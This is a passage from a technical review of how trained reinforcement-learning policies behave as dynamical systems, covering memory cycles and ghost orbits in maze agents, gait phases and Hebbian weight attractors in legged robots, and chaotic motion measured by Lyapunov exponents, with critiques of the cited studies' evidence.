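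The quadruped's lasting shift in timing is what we would expect from a neutral direction. Its walking loop is therefore probably a different kind of cycle from the maze agents' loops, with the quadruped's body and memory together sustaining its loop and restarts keeping the maze loops in time. A simple experiment could test this in the mazes by removing the restart and making the agent walk back to the start by itself.

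### Kicks and contraction

Li and colleagues attribute the cycles to what they call a periodically kicked drive. The memory receives the same sequence of inputs in each episode, so its state stops depending on its starting point and settles into a cycle with the same period. The name comes from the study of oscillators that are pushed suddenly at regular intervals.

Kicking an oscillator at regular intervals doesn't guarantee a stable cycle. *Dynamics of Periodically-kicked Oscillators* (Lin and Young, 2010) reviews a model in which each kick moves the state off its limit cycle by up to A. The state then returns at rate λ, but its speed around the cycle depends on how far out it is, and the shear σ sets how strongly. The ratio σA/λ largely determines the outcome. With A and λ both at 0.1, the Lyapunov exponent was mostly near zero at σ = 0.05, where the oscillator tends to drift relative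 to the kicks. It was mostly negative at σ = 0.25, where the oscillator tended to lock to the kicks, and mostly positive at σ = 2 and 4, which means chaos.

Li and colleagues' theorem avoids these cases by assuming more. It requires a region that the memory never leaves and in which every step multiplies the distance between any two hidden states by at most λ, where λ is less than 1. This λ is a factor per step, not Lin and Young's rate. Over an episode of T steps, the distance is multiplied by at most λᵀ, so the map for the whole episode has exactly one fixed point, and the memory converges to a single cycle from anywhere in the region. Russo, di Bernardo and Sontag (2010), in *Global Entrainment of Transcriptional Systems to Periodic Inputs*, prove the continuous-time version for gene circuits. They also warn that some systems settle under every constant input but respond chaotically to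 a simple oscillating one. An auditor who searches for fixed points with the input frozen, as in the pendulum and quadruped studies, could miss this chaotic response.

The theorem is sound, but the evidence that a trained policy meets its condition is weak. Li and colleagues calculated the eigenvalues of the memory's local rate of change at 50 points along one GRU agent's cycle, using an approximation that leaves out the inputs. Every eigenvalue had a negative real part, and they take this to show that the memory contracts throughout.

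That test applies to continuous time, but these networks update in steps. The rate of change is f(h) − h, so each of its eigenvalues is an eigenvalue of the update minus 1. For the two-variable machine at k = 0.5, the update has eigenvalues 0.80 ± 0.64i, with modulus 1.02, so disturbances grow. Subtracting 1 gives −0.20 ± 0.64i, and because these have negative real parts, the continuous-time test would wrongly classify the machine as stable.

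Checking each point separately is also not enough, as the pair of alternating matrices in the pendulum section showed. Russo and colleagues instead require the distance, measured the same way at every point, to shrink at all of them. The replay experiment described next is better evidence than the eigenvalues because it runs the actual network on its actual inputs.

### A search from 100,000 hidden states

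The replay experiment uses the drive as a probe. For a given policy and task, the search works as follows:

1. Record one full cycle of T observations and the actions that the agent took.
2. Draw 100,000 random hidden states.
3. Replay the observations to each of them in a loop for 1,000 steps, with the maze or game disconnected.
4. Run one more cycle and discard any hidden state that doesn't return to where it began it. In the retained cycles the mismatch was around 10⁻⁵.
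5. Keep only the cycles in which the network would choose the recorded action at every step.

The last step is the action-consistency filter. In the live system, the agent's actions determine what it sees next, so a cycle can sustain itself only if its actions reproduce the observations that drive it. Replications of the search should use a warm-up that lasts a whole number of cycles, because the published pseudocode stops the warm-up at 1,000 steps and then restarts the recording from the beginning. This creates a jump in the input unless the cycle length T divides 1,000.

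In the GRU policy that Li and colleagues illustrate, the replay produced many different stable cycles. Most were what they call "ghost orbits", cycles that fail the filter. The single tanh unit from the motor cortex section, h(t+1) = tanh(1.5 h(t) + o(t)), can produce one. If o alternates between 0.1 and −0.1, the unit has two stable cycles, one between 0.84 and 0.88 and the other between −0.84 and −0.88. Suppose a positive h means "go right" and the recording comes from an agent that went right throughout. The negative cycle is just as stable under the replayed input, but it would send the agent left.

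Ghost orbits also limit where the theorem applies. A memory that contracted everywhere would have only one response to a given input, so this GRU policy contracts only within separate regions. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, call the number of stable responses the echo index. An index above one can be useful. For example, a network that keeps a running sum modulo N needs N responses to the same later inputs, one for each starting value of the sum. But they also show that the index can change with the input while the weights stay the same, which they identify as a possible source of errors.

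This may be the study's most useful idea for an auditor. A disturbance could leave a robot's memory responding wrongly to ordinary sensor readings, and a search of the policy at constant input would not reveal it. Replaying a recorded gait from many initial hidden states takes little compute, and each ghost orbit it finds provides a state from which to start a test with the robot attached.

However, the share of random states that end in ghost orbits is not a failure rate. Li and colleagues draw each component of the starting state from a standard normal distribution, so about 32% of the components lie outside the range from −1 to 1, which a GRU that starts from zero never leaves. Estimating the risk of failure would require starting from states that the agent reaches after realistic disturbances.

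In a deterministic world, passing the filter by matching every action proves that the cycle exists in the live system, but not that the system returns to it after a disturbance, because the hidden states converged while the observations were fixed.

The two-variable machine at k = 0.5 would pass the filter at its origin, which counts as a cycle of length one, even though the origin repels when the plant is connected. If we replay x = 0, the memory decays to zero from any start and the machine issues the command zero, as recorded. The filter is safer in a maze, because a small enough disturbance changes no action and the replayed observations are then the true ones. In a robot with continuous torques, even a very small disturbance can change the action, so the replayed observations may differ from the true ones.

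### Matching cycles to behaviour

Li and colleagues also asked whether similar behaviour produces similar cycles. They turned each route into a grid of numbers that are highest along the route and fall with distance from it, so that neighbouring routes have similar grids. They reduced each neural cycle to its centroid, the average of its hidden states. The "geometry" they compared is therefore the arrangement of the centroids and does not include the shapes of the cycles.

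They compared the grid values with the hidden-state values using canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighted sum of each set so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. With 20,000 cycles per setting, the correlation exceeded 0.7 in all of the first ten pairs. The distances between cycle centres also correlated with the distances between routes, at 0.95 for a Mamba policy in mazes, 0.85 for a Mamba policy in the game Jumper, and 0.75 for a GRU policy in Jumper.

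In a control with 10,000 artificial cycles, the correlations fell sharply after the third pair. Li and colleagues conclude that training produced the match. But the control was weak, because they built its hidden states from random noise, adjusted at each step so that the output layer would choose the right action, and never ran the network's dynamics. Averaging such states over a cycle leaves little information beyond how often the agent took each action.

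A real recurrent network receives different observations on different routes, so even an untrained one would end up with different average states. The comparison therefore needs an untrained network as a baseline. The influence of observations on the network's state would also help explain the reported finding that networks of different designs trace similar loops on the same level. If the memory mostly follows what the agent sees, agents that take the same route should have similar loops.

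### Injecting a finished memory

The strongest result comes from an intervention in the mazes, where an agent with an empty memory typically needed about 250 steps to find the goal and settle on a route. Li and colleagues took a hidden state from an agent that had already settled and injected it at the start of a new run. They then divided the state into the dimensions that the canonical correlation analysis had ranked highest and the rest, and repeated the injection with one part randomised.

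| Hidden state at the start | Most common convergence time |
| --- | --- |
| Empty | about 250 steps |
| Complete state from a settled cycle | about 50 steps |
| Top-ranked dimensions kept, the rest randomised | about 50 steps |
| Top-ranked dimensions randomised, the rest kept | about 250 steps |

The top-ranked dimensions evidently encode what the agent has learned about the maze. Randomising them made it about as slow as an agent that had never seen the maze, but no slower, so the loss of that information explains the slowdown without any general damage to the network. The dimensions behind the correlations therefore influence behaviour, at least in the GRU policy tested, which was trained by evolution strategies.

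It is less clear that the cycle matters. Injecting a single state was enough, and a stored route would help the agent whether or not its memory later returned to the same values. One could test the cycle itself by injecting a state from a ghost orbit. If the agent recovers as quickly as it would from an empty memory, ghost orbits are harmless in practice. If it takes longer, they are a failure mode that no test starting from an empty memory would find.

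### Outside episodic tasks

*Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, where enemies or prey keep moving, fit the pattern less well. After a nudge, the hidden state often wandered for a long time before it approached a stable cycle. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a short, repeating sequence of observations and actions. On some levels, the hidden state did partly settle again.

Walking over uneven ground is more like these games than like a fixed maze, and a walking robot is not reset to its starting position every few seconds. Li and colleagues studied only tasks with episodes. They expect that policies for continuous control without episodes might have fixed points or chaotic attractors, but they did not test any. Extending their findings to robots is therefore conjecture. The quadruped's gait cycle is consistent with that extension, but studies of simulated walkers have measured positive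 Lyapunov exponents.

Hidden states in continuous control may also need a different description. Leeftink and colleagues propose that an ideal memory tracks how the expected future cost would change if the robot's state changed slightly. Training recurrent policies to track this quantity improved their performance on two simulated humanoids, the Unitree H1 and the Berkeley humanoid. On a smaller balancing task, however, most networks trained on reward alone encoded no more of this quantity than a linear readout could recover from the state of the controlled system. A description of the ideal controller may therefore not describe the policy being audited.

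## Walking policies without a recurrent hidden state

Many walking robots run on feedforward policies, which have no hidden state to search for fixed points or cycles. Designers often give these policies a short record of the past instead. The humanoid walking policy in *SEEC* (2025) receives a five-step history of observations, its previous actions and the sine and cosine of the gait phase as a clock signal. *GaitSpan* (2026) gives a humanoid policy its last action and a similar clock.

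Walking itself may not need recurrence. *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) retrained a humanoid's long short-term memory (LSTM) policy as a feedforward one. Over three training runs, the energy used per distance stayed within 3–7% of the original. The feedforward policy failed only when training included a motion-imitation term, getting stuck in more than 85% of trials with random commands, compared with under 20% for the recurrent policy.

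### How the body carries the rhythm

A feedforward network "fail[s] to generate rhythmic output without rhythmic input", as Liu, Adeniji and colleagues (2019) put it in *Recurrent Control Nets as Central Pattern Generators for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This is true of the network alone, because a constant observation always produces the same action. But a walking robot's observations change as it moves. If s is the plant state and the policy π observes it directly, the closed loop is

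s(t+1) = F(s(t), π(s(t))).

The policy and the body it controls together form a dynamical system, which can have a limit cycle because the body's positions and velocities carry over from one time step to the next.

Some machines can walk without a policy. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes Tad McGeer's passive walker, which has no sensors or motors and walks downhill in a stable limit cycle. This stability is fragile. *Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking* (2014) reports that the simplest model of such a walker has a very small, thin basin of attraction with a fractal-like shape.

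Ahn and Hogan (2012), in *A Simple State-Determined Model Reproduces Entrainment and Phase-Locking of Human Walking*, analysed a walker on level ground that one can solve by hand. It is an 80-kilogram point mass on two massless legs. The rear ankle pushes off like a spring, with a torque that depends only on the ankle's current angle, so the controller has no memory. Let E be the kinetic energy just before a foot lands. The landing removes three quarters of it, and the ankle then adds a fixed amount, about 102 joules with their parameters:

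E(n+1) = 0.25 E(n) + 102.

The fixed point is 136 joules, and any deviation shrinks to a quarter of its size at each step. A walker that starts with 272 joules has 170 after one step, 144 after two and 138 after three. If it starts with less than about 13 joules, it can't get over its front leg and stops walking. The walker therefore has a stable gait and a basin of attraction with a lower boundary, although its controller stores nothing.

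A trained policy can also produce a rhythm that its designers did not build in. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a real four-legged robot learned a periodic gait without a trajectory generator or any rule requiring periodic motion. It returned to that gait in all ten tests with disturbances.

The body's rhythm also appears in the network's activations. In *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion*, Jia, Roche and How (2026) fitted a linear map to the successive activations of a feedforward policy for a simulated quadruped, using one run at each of three speeds. Most of the activity (78–89% of the fitted weight) was near the frequency at which the feet rose and fell, or near twice that frequency. The policy received a clock signal and four frames of observations, so its activations could have been following the clock, the legs or both. As with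 the rotations in motor cortex, such activity doesn't show that the network generates its own rhythm.

### Gait phases in a simulated runner

In March 2026, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, looked for the phases of a gait in recorded motion. They studied HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. Its policy receives 17 numbers describing the body's height, pitch, joint angles and velocities, and controls six motors. It has no clock and receives no past readings or actions, so the body carries all of the state. The team recorded five runs of 1,000 steps each, then:

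1. Placed the recorded states on a plane using UMAP, a method that keeps similar states close together.
2. Grouped them into clusters, trying every number of clusters from 2 to 20.
3. Kept the number that made the next cluster most predictable from the current one, which was ten. They call these clusters phases.
4. Approximated the policy within each phase by a simpler model that adds up a separate curve for each sensor reading.

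The robot alternated between a cycle of six phases, numbered 0 to 5, and a longer cycle of all ten phases. The two cycles separate after phase 5, in which the robot is in the air. Of the 546 states in that phase, 276 led to phase 0 and 244 to phase 6. In phase 6 the body leans further back, and the robot makes an extra landing and jump before returning to phase 0.

Based on the published counts, always guessing the most common next phase would be right about 85% of the time. That figure comes from the same runs used to determine the phases, and the team did not check it on new runs. The simpler models explained 61% to 90% of the variation in the policy's actions, depending on the phase.

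In the states that led to phase 6, the pitching speed of the body had a stronger influence on the motor torques. Yasui and colleagues interpret this as the rule by which the policy switches between cycles. But when a fixed policy without memory runs in a deterministic simulator, the full state determines what follows, so the nearly even split shows only that phase 5 groups together states with different futures. The team also separated the states by outcome before fitting the two models, so they didn't test whether pitching speed predicts the branch. One could test this by changing the pitching speed in mid-air and checking whether the robot switches cycles.

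### Ant and Walker2D

The same method did not find consistent phases in other bodies. In May, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matuki and Sato, 2026) revised it and applied it to HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D. Each data point now contained the current state and action as well as the next state and action. The team also replaced the rule for choosing the number of clusters, because the old one favoured large clusters in which the robot stayed for many steps. The new score is

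C = Σ wᵢ (1 − Pᵢᵢ) max Pᵢⱼ,

where wᵢ is the share of steps in phase i, Pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from phase i to phase j, and the maximum is over the other phases.

| Body | Score C, original method | Score C, revised method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah | 0.775 | 0.846 |
| Ant | 0.174 | 0.462 |
| Walker2D | 0.007 | 0.023 |

The formula penalises long phases twice, so Walker2D's low score may not indicate a failure. If every phase lasts seven steps and always leads to the same successor, both factors are 1/7 and C is only 0.02, even though the gait is perfectly regular. Comparing bodies by this score is therefore misleading. HalfCheetah scores well partly because each of its phases lasts about one step, so its phases may be little more than numbered samples of a stride.

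Adding the next state and action to each data point helps separate similar postures that lead to different movements. With a memoryless policy and a deterministic simulator, however, the current state already determines both. Adding them also makes the next phase easier to predict, since each data point then includes part of the following one. A monitor on a real robot would have to wait a step before it could identify the current phase.

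Neither study connects the phases to falls. The March study describes phases 6 to 9 as the result of failing to return from phase 5 to phase 0, but the robot recovered its stride and kept running. The May study found that Walker2D dragged one leg almost like a rod, which is odd but not a fall. Since the LSTM quadruped's chance of recovering depended heavily on when it was pushed, the obvious next experiment is to push these robots in every phase. The phases would be useful for auditing if they predicted recovery better than the time since the last footfall does.

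### Weights that change as the robot moves

A feedforward network can also store its past in its connections. Dittrich, van Diggelen and Floreano (2026), in *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion*, studied networks whose weights keep changing after training. Hebbian learning adjusts each connection according to the activity of the two neurons it joins. For a connection from neuron j to neuron i, the change is

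Δw = η (a x̄ⱼ x̄ᵢ + b x̄ⱼ + c x̄ᵢ + d),

where x̄ⱼ and x̄ᵢ are the neurons' average activations over the last M control steps. An evolutionary algorithm chooses the coefficients a, b, c and d and the learning rate η for each connection, using the robot's reward. These numbers then stay fixed, while the weights start at random values and change during each run. After every update, the program divides all the weights in a layer by the largest absolute value among them, which keeps them between −1 and 1.

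This division also lets the weights settle. Suppose the average activations are constant, so that every update adds the same Δw to a given connection, and let D be the largest absolute change in the layer. Each weight then approaches Δw/D, and once the largest weight has settled, the other weights' distances from their limits shrink by a factor of 1 + D at each update. If the averages instead rise and fall with each stride, Δw does too, and the weights can also cycle.

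A longer averaging window removes the stride's rhythm from the update. HalfCheetah acts 20 times a second, and the team found a frequency peak in its actions near 4 cycles a second, or one cycle every five steps. Averaging a sine wave of that frequency over two steps leaves 81% of its amplitude, averaging over four leaves 25%, and averaging over ten cancels it.

The team varied the window and the update frequency and classified 1,440 runs for each combination. The share that converged to a fixed point, by their criterion, was:

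| Averaging window | 1 update per second | 5 per second | 10 per second | 20 per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step | 99.9% | 64.4% | 21.9% | 21.4% |
| 4 steps | 99.9% | 81.7% | 55.0% | 36.6% |
| 10 steps | 99.9% | 94.4% | 75.7% | 66.0% |
| 20 steps | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.9% |

The effect of the window fits this explanation, but the effect of the update frequency is harder to judge. A run counted as converged if the average weight change per control step after the first 5% of the run was less than 90% of the average during that first 5%, so the weights could still be changing. Suppose the first update in a 1,000-step run makes a large jump and every later update makes a smaller change of constant size. At 20 updates per second, the run counts as converged only if the later changes are below about 15% of the jump, but at one update per second, they can be half the size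 of the jump. Some of the 99.9% could therefore be networks whose weights never settled.

### Freezing the weights and hitting the robot

The difference between a cycle and a fixed point mattered when the team stopped the updates during a run. In a HalfCheetah that updated its weights at every step without averaging, the weights oscillated at the same frequencies as the actions. Freezing them left the robot unable to move, so the changing weights were helping to drive the gait. Freezing had only a minor effect on a robot with a ten-step window and an update every four steps, whose weights had already settled. (For the oscillating weights, freezing at the average, as in the quadruped study, would be a fairer test.)

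Dittrich and colleagues then hung a 50-kilogram pendulum in the path of a robot of the second kind. The robot had never encountered such an obstacle during training, and it hit the pendulum about 19 seconds into a 50-second run. The reward dropped and the weights briefly changed rapidly, but the robot regained its gait and the weights returned almost exactly to their earlier values.

The team conclude that the network has a single fixed-point attractor. One collision can show only that the weights return after that disturbance, so other attractors could still exist. A separate test, in which weights from five random starting points converged to the same small region, gives better evidence about the basin. After the collision, the weights could also have returned only because the gait did, as with the quadruped's memory after a push. Repeating the collision with the weights frozen would show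 whether the weight changes helped the robot recover.

Fixed points were less common in four-legged robots. On a simulated Unitree Go1, the team tried a 20-step window with one update every ten control steps. Of the 25 training runs that produced stable walking, the weights converged to a fixed point in 9 and kept cycling in 16. In networks trained to control an Ant with damaged legs, the weights always cycled, even with the same slow updates and long window. An auditor therefore can't infer the type of attractor from the update settings.

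### Where a controller's state can live

The previous action is an easily overlooked form of memory. Suppose a feedforward policy receives its own last action and computes a(t) = −tanh(2a(t−1)) whenever the sensor readings are constant. Its action then alternates between about 0.96 and −0.96 forever. This one extra input makes the policy effectively recurrent, so it can produce a rhythm without rhythmic sensor readings. An auditor can search such a policy for fixed points and cycles by treating the last action as its hidden state.

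A short observation history can matter just as much. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a feedforward policy for a 68-kilogram quadruped to keep walking after a motor failed. Increasing its history from one observation to two gave the largest improvement, and longer histories added little. The policy didn't observe joint velocities, so the second observation probably helped by letting it estimate them from successive positions, as in the angle-only pendulum.

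Clocks store the gait's phase outside the network. A clock that runs at a fixed rate never corrects a timing error, but Gravina and colleagues let the policy speed up or slow down its clock. In *Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators* (2024), the oscillators of one policy received feedback from the ground forces and settled within about 10 seconds, mostly into a trot or a gait in which all four legs move together. Without that feedback, the same policy with identical weights kept the phases it started with and never settled into a particular gait.

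Commands in transit to the motors are also part of the state. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, measured a delay of 76 milliseconds in a 300-dollar robot, so at 50 commands per second about four are in transit at any time. They then delayed the joint readings of two policies by up to a further 320 milliseconds. The LSTM policy kept its rhythm, while the feedforward policy's movements shrank. They conclude that the LSTM generates its own rhythm. But both networks still received observations, just late, so the test mainly shows that the LSTM tolerates delay. Holding every observation constant would test their claim directly.

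| Where the state lives | What it stores | What a study of hidden units alone would miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Body and motors | Positions, velocities and commands in transit | The gait cycle and the edge of its basin, as in the walker of Ahn and Hogan |
| Hidden units | Recurrent memory, as in the cycles found by Li and colleagues | Whether the memory is stable once the body is connected, and which of them sustains the rhythm |
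| Weights | The effect of past activity on the connections | That the network itself changes, so fixed points found for one set of weights may later disappear |
| Observation history | Recent sensor readings and actions | Different responses to the same current reading, and rhythms sustained through the last action |
| Clock | The phase of the gait | Timing errors that persist, and which gait the legs settle into |

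An auditor can check in simulation whether such a list is complete for a particular robot. The auditor saves every quantity on the list mid-run, lets the robot continue, then restores the saved values and runs it again with the same random numbers. If the two continuations differ, some part of the state is missing from the list. Once the list is complete, the step-to-step map, which others have used to study a humanoid's gait, applies to a feedforward policy as well as to a recurrent one. A test of recovery should disturb each stored quantity in turn, because a push to the body may never put the clock or the weights into the state from which the robot falls.

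## Chaotic motion under trained policies

The gaits described so far repeat, at least approximately. But in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) found simulated walkers whose policies score well even though two runs that start almost identically soon have little in common. These walkers have positive Lyapunov exponents, whereas Li and colleagues had found mostly negative ones in mazes and video games.

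### Estimating a spectrum of exponents

Comparing two runs measures only the fastest rate of separation. A system with N state variables has N exponents, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_N, which describe how the dynamics stretch or squeeze a tiny ellipsoid of starting states along each of its axes. Young and Pugeault estimate all N with a standard method:

1. Start the robot in some state and make N copies, each with one state variable shifted by 0.0001.
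2. Run the original and the copies for 10 steps under the same policy.
3. Measure the gap between each copy and the original. Keep the direction of the first gap, and remove from every later gap any part that lies along the ones before it.
4. Record the logarithm of each gap's growth and rescale the gaps to 0.0001.
5. Continue for 1,000 steps and average the growth per step.

Without the removal in step 3, all the gaps would turn towards the fastest-growing direction, and the method would return the same value, λ₁, N times. Without the rescaling, the gaps would grow as large as the motion and then stop growing. Young and Pugeault averaged the results over 20 starting states.

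The sum of the exponents is the rate at which the ellipsoid's volume grows or shrinks. They classify a system by two signs:

| Largest exponent | Sum of exponents | Classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative | Negative | Stable |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable |

The middle row describes a chaotic attractor, a bounded set that draws in nearby trajectories, although neighbouring trajectories on it separate exponentially. Both can happen because the dynamics stretch the ellipsoid in some directions, squeeze it more strongly in others and fold it back into the same region.

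The signs of the exponents alone don't establish that the motion stays bounded. When the two-variable machine from the first section runs away with its command saturated, its exponents are ln 1.1 = 0.10 and ln 0.5 = −0.69. One is positive and their sum is negative, so the machine counts as chaotic by this test, although x grows forever. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) also notes that an unstable equilibrium can have a positive exponent without any chaos.

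An exponent of zero can be equally misleading. The walker's state includes the horizontal position of its torso. Unless the policy observes and corrects this position, a walker that starts a millimetre further forward on flat ground stays that far ahead. Without such correction, even a flawless gait would have a largest exponent of zero, so an auditor should not require a negative one.

### Seven tasks and three training algorithms

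Young and Pugeault trained policies on seven simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They used three algorithms, each with three random seeds per task. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) and TD3 learn from stored experience, and here they produced policies without memory. Dreamer V3 learns a model of the environment and trains a recurrent policy on the model's predictions.

On the three simple tasks, which involve moving a point mass or balancing a pole on a cart, the largest Lyapunov exponent was negative under SAC and TD3. Under Dreamer V3, it was between 0.015 and 0.033, so the motion was mildly chaotic, and the system kept circling near the target instead of settling. All three algorithms produced chaotic motion on the other four tasks, in which a two-legged walker stands, walks or runs and a two-legged "cheetah" runs.

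Dreamer V3's exponent for walking was 0.161 per step, which doubles a small gap every 4.3 steps. In one example, Young and Pugeault changed the initial angle of an SAC walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees. The runs diverged significantly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards varied considerably. At Dreamer V3's rate, a gap of 0.0005 degrees would grow to 1.6 degrees in 50 steps. Sensors ten times more accurate would delay the same separation by only 14 steps.

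The mild chaos of Dreamer V3 on the simple tasks is less certain. The method shifts only the body's variables, but this policy's hidden state is also part of the closed loop, so the measured spectrum is incomplete. The hidden state includes 32 variables, each normally drawn at random from 32 discrete values. Different draws would separate two runs even if the loop were stable. Even with identical draws, a tiny change in a sensor reading could change one of these values and produce a sudden jump. Running the policy twice from exactly the same state would show how much of the separation is random.

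### How a training objective can turn fractal

Sensitivity to the starting state can also make a policy's score sensitive to its weights. Reinforcement learning usually maximises a discounted return, in which a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, with γ slightly below 1. In their theorem, Wang and colleagues compare the rate of discounting with the largest exponent λ.

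Suppose two runs start a distance δ apart, and call the size of the attractor 1. The gap grows as δe^(λt), so the runs become effectively unrelated after about ln(1/δ)/λ steps. The rewards after that point make up a share of the discounted total equal to

γ^(ln(1/δ)/λ) = δ^α, with α = −ln γ / λ.

If α is above 1, this share shrinks faster than δ, and the return changes smoothly with the starting state. If λ exceeds −ln γ, α is below 1, and the change in return divided by δ can grow without limit as δ shrinks. The return may then have no gradient, and its graph can be fractal, with jagged detail at every scale. The same holds for a small change in the policy's weights, because it shifts the state slightly and that shift then grows.

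For γ = 0.99, a common choice, the threshold is 0.01005 per step. At Dreamer V3's walking exponent of 0.161, α is 0.062. Two runs that start 0.0001 apart become unrelated after 57 steps, with 56% of the discounted return still to come. If they start ten thousand times closer together, 32% is still to come when they become unrelated. An auditor who scores such a policy from a grid of starting states therefore can't safely interpolate between the scores.

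But exceeding the threshold doesn't prove the objective is fractal. The theorem only limits how rough the objective can be, and Wang and colleagues point out that a constant cost gives a perfectly smooth objective however chaotic the motion is. For the objective to be fractal, the reward must differ between the separating trajectories. The result also concerns infinitely long runs. With a finite horizon and differentiable dynamics, the objective is smooth, although it may be too steep for its gradient to be useful.

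To test the idea, they randomly shifted a policy's weights and measured how quickly the variance of the objective grew with the size of the shift. At γ = 0.9, the estimated α was about 0.99 for a pendulum, which is consistent with a smooth objective, and 0.43 for the acrobot, a two-link pendulum known for chaotic motion. These policies had random weights, so the experiment shows how rough the objective can be at the start of training but doesn't measure its roughness around a trained policy.

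Training can succeed anyway because policy-gradient methods add noise to the actions. In *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2024) show that Gaussian noise smooths the objective as heat diffusion would, removing the finest detail first. Too little noise leaves the objective jagged, but too much can erase the best solution, especially if its region of attraction is very small. In their experiments, both extremes prevented a one-legged hopper from learning to stand. Engineers usually switch the noise off after training, and the return of the noiseless policy can be much rougher than the one that training optimised, so an auditor should measure that policy's exponents.

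### Penalising divergence during training

Young and Pugeault also tried to train the chaos away. Dreamer V3 already predicts what will happen after a given state, and its predictions vary because they involve random draws. The team generated three predicted futures from the same state, calculated the variance among them at each step and added it to the quantity that training minimises:

L = L_Dreamer + Σ [Var(S_t) + Var(H_t)],

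where S_t contains the predicted body states and H_t the predicted hidden states. The policy therefore has an incentive to choose actions after which the predicted futures stay close together. They then tested the trained policies with Gaussian noise added to every observation.

| Task | Exponent, before → after | Reward, before → after | Performance under noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointmass | 0.0326 → −0.0275 | 870 → 881 | No test |
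| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 → 0.0231 | 979 → 971 | Better |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 → 0.0235 | 781 → 866 | Better |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 → 0.0654 | 973 → 962 | Similar |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 → 0.1405 | 949 → 951 | Better |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 → 0.1106 | 646 → 698 | Better |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 → 0.0283 | 738 → 675 | Similar |

The penalty improved performance under noise in four of the six tasks tested, but changes in the exponents don't explain which ones. Walker Stand's exponent fell the most, yet its score under noise stayed about the same, while Cartpole Swingup scored better although its exponent rose. One reason may be that an exponent describes how tiny gaps between trajectories grow, whereas the noise had a standard deviation of up to 1, ten thousand times the shift used to measure the exponents. The penalty also acts on the spread of whole predictions, including spread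 from the policy's own random actions, so it may make a policy more cautious without making its motion much less chaotic. With only three training runs each, exponents that differ by a few thousandths could also differ by chance.

Young (2026), in *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos*, a doctoral thesis, describes the penalty as a tuneable trade-off between performance and predictability.

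### Fine-tuning towards one good run

A later method reduced the exponents much further. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, start with a finished policy, run it from 128 starting states and keep the run with the highest reward. They then replace the task's reward with

R = 1 / (1 + (κd)²),

and continue training. To calculate d, they find the point on the saved run closest to the robot's current observation. The next point on that run becomes the target, and d is the distance between the target and the robot's next observation. The constant κ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance.

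Their explanation for the chaos is that ordinary rewards leave much of the body's state free. For example, the humanoid's walking reward depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso, so training doesn't directly reward correcting a stray arm. Something must also amplify the deviation, such as the instability of an upright body, because a deviation that nothing corrects might simply persist, giving an exponent of zero. The results still support the claim that the reward matters. Fine-tuning cut the exponent of an SAC humanoid from 0.192 to 0.0034 in walking, and its average reward rose slightly. A gap between trajectories would double every 3.6 steps at the original exponent, while at 0.0034 it still grows about 30-fold over 1,000 steps.

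On five of the six SAC tasks, the new exponent is also below 0.01005, the threshold at which the objective can become fractal. The improvement was less consistent for PPO. The average exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053 on Walker Walk and fell only from 0.107 to 0.064 on Walker Run, although the paper reports a reduction of about an order of magnitude for both algorithms.

A lower exponent doesn't mean a larger basin of attraction. Young and Pugeault acknowledge that a robot starting far from the states visited in the reference run may converge poorly or not at all. Fine-tuning could therefore make a policy more predictable after a tiny disturbance without helping it recover from a large one.

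### Could simulated contact cause the chaos?

All four tasks in which every algorithm produced chaos involve contact with the ground, and the pole on a cart does not. Contact can amplify small differences because if a foot lands one time step earlier in one run than in another, the ground pushes on the two robots at different times. Simulators also approximate these abrupt forces, so some of the divergence might come from the simulator's settings rather than the mechanics of walking.

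Motion can be sensitive to small differences even without contact. Ramesh and Ravindran (2022), in *Physics-Informed Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies for seven simulated machines without contact or friction. The finite-time exponents were negative for a reaching arm, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. They were positive, between 0.32 and 0.81, for four machines with more links than motors, even though SAC solved all four tasks. These values come from continuous-time equations, so their sizes can't be compared with the per-step values for the walkers. The measurement stopped when the machine reached its goal, so it shows that swinging up is sensitive to small differences, but not that the machine then stays on a chaotic attractor.

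Contact does not make chaos inevitable either. The fine-tuned SAC humanoid had a far lower exponent while walking in the same simulator as before. In Ahn and Hogan's walker, each landing removes most of the kinetic energy, which helps different starting speeds converge.

Young and Pugeault's 2024 study included a controller that took no actions. The largest Lyapunov exponent under this controller was zero, and they concluded that the environments are naturally insensitive to small disturbances. The test doesn't justify that conclusion for the walker, because the robot collapses without motor commands. The test therefore mainly measures a body lying on the floor, where the contacts hardly change, and doesn't show how the simulator behaves when feet repeatedly strike the ground.

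The choice of estimator matters less, since the team found positive exponents for SAC walkers both in 2024, by comparing slightly separated runs, and in 2026, by using derivatives on a different version of the tasks. A direct test would keep the policy fixed and vary the simulator's time step and contact stiffness. If the exponent changed greatly, it would be weak evidence about a real robot.

### Chaos, falling and lying on the floor

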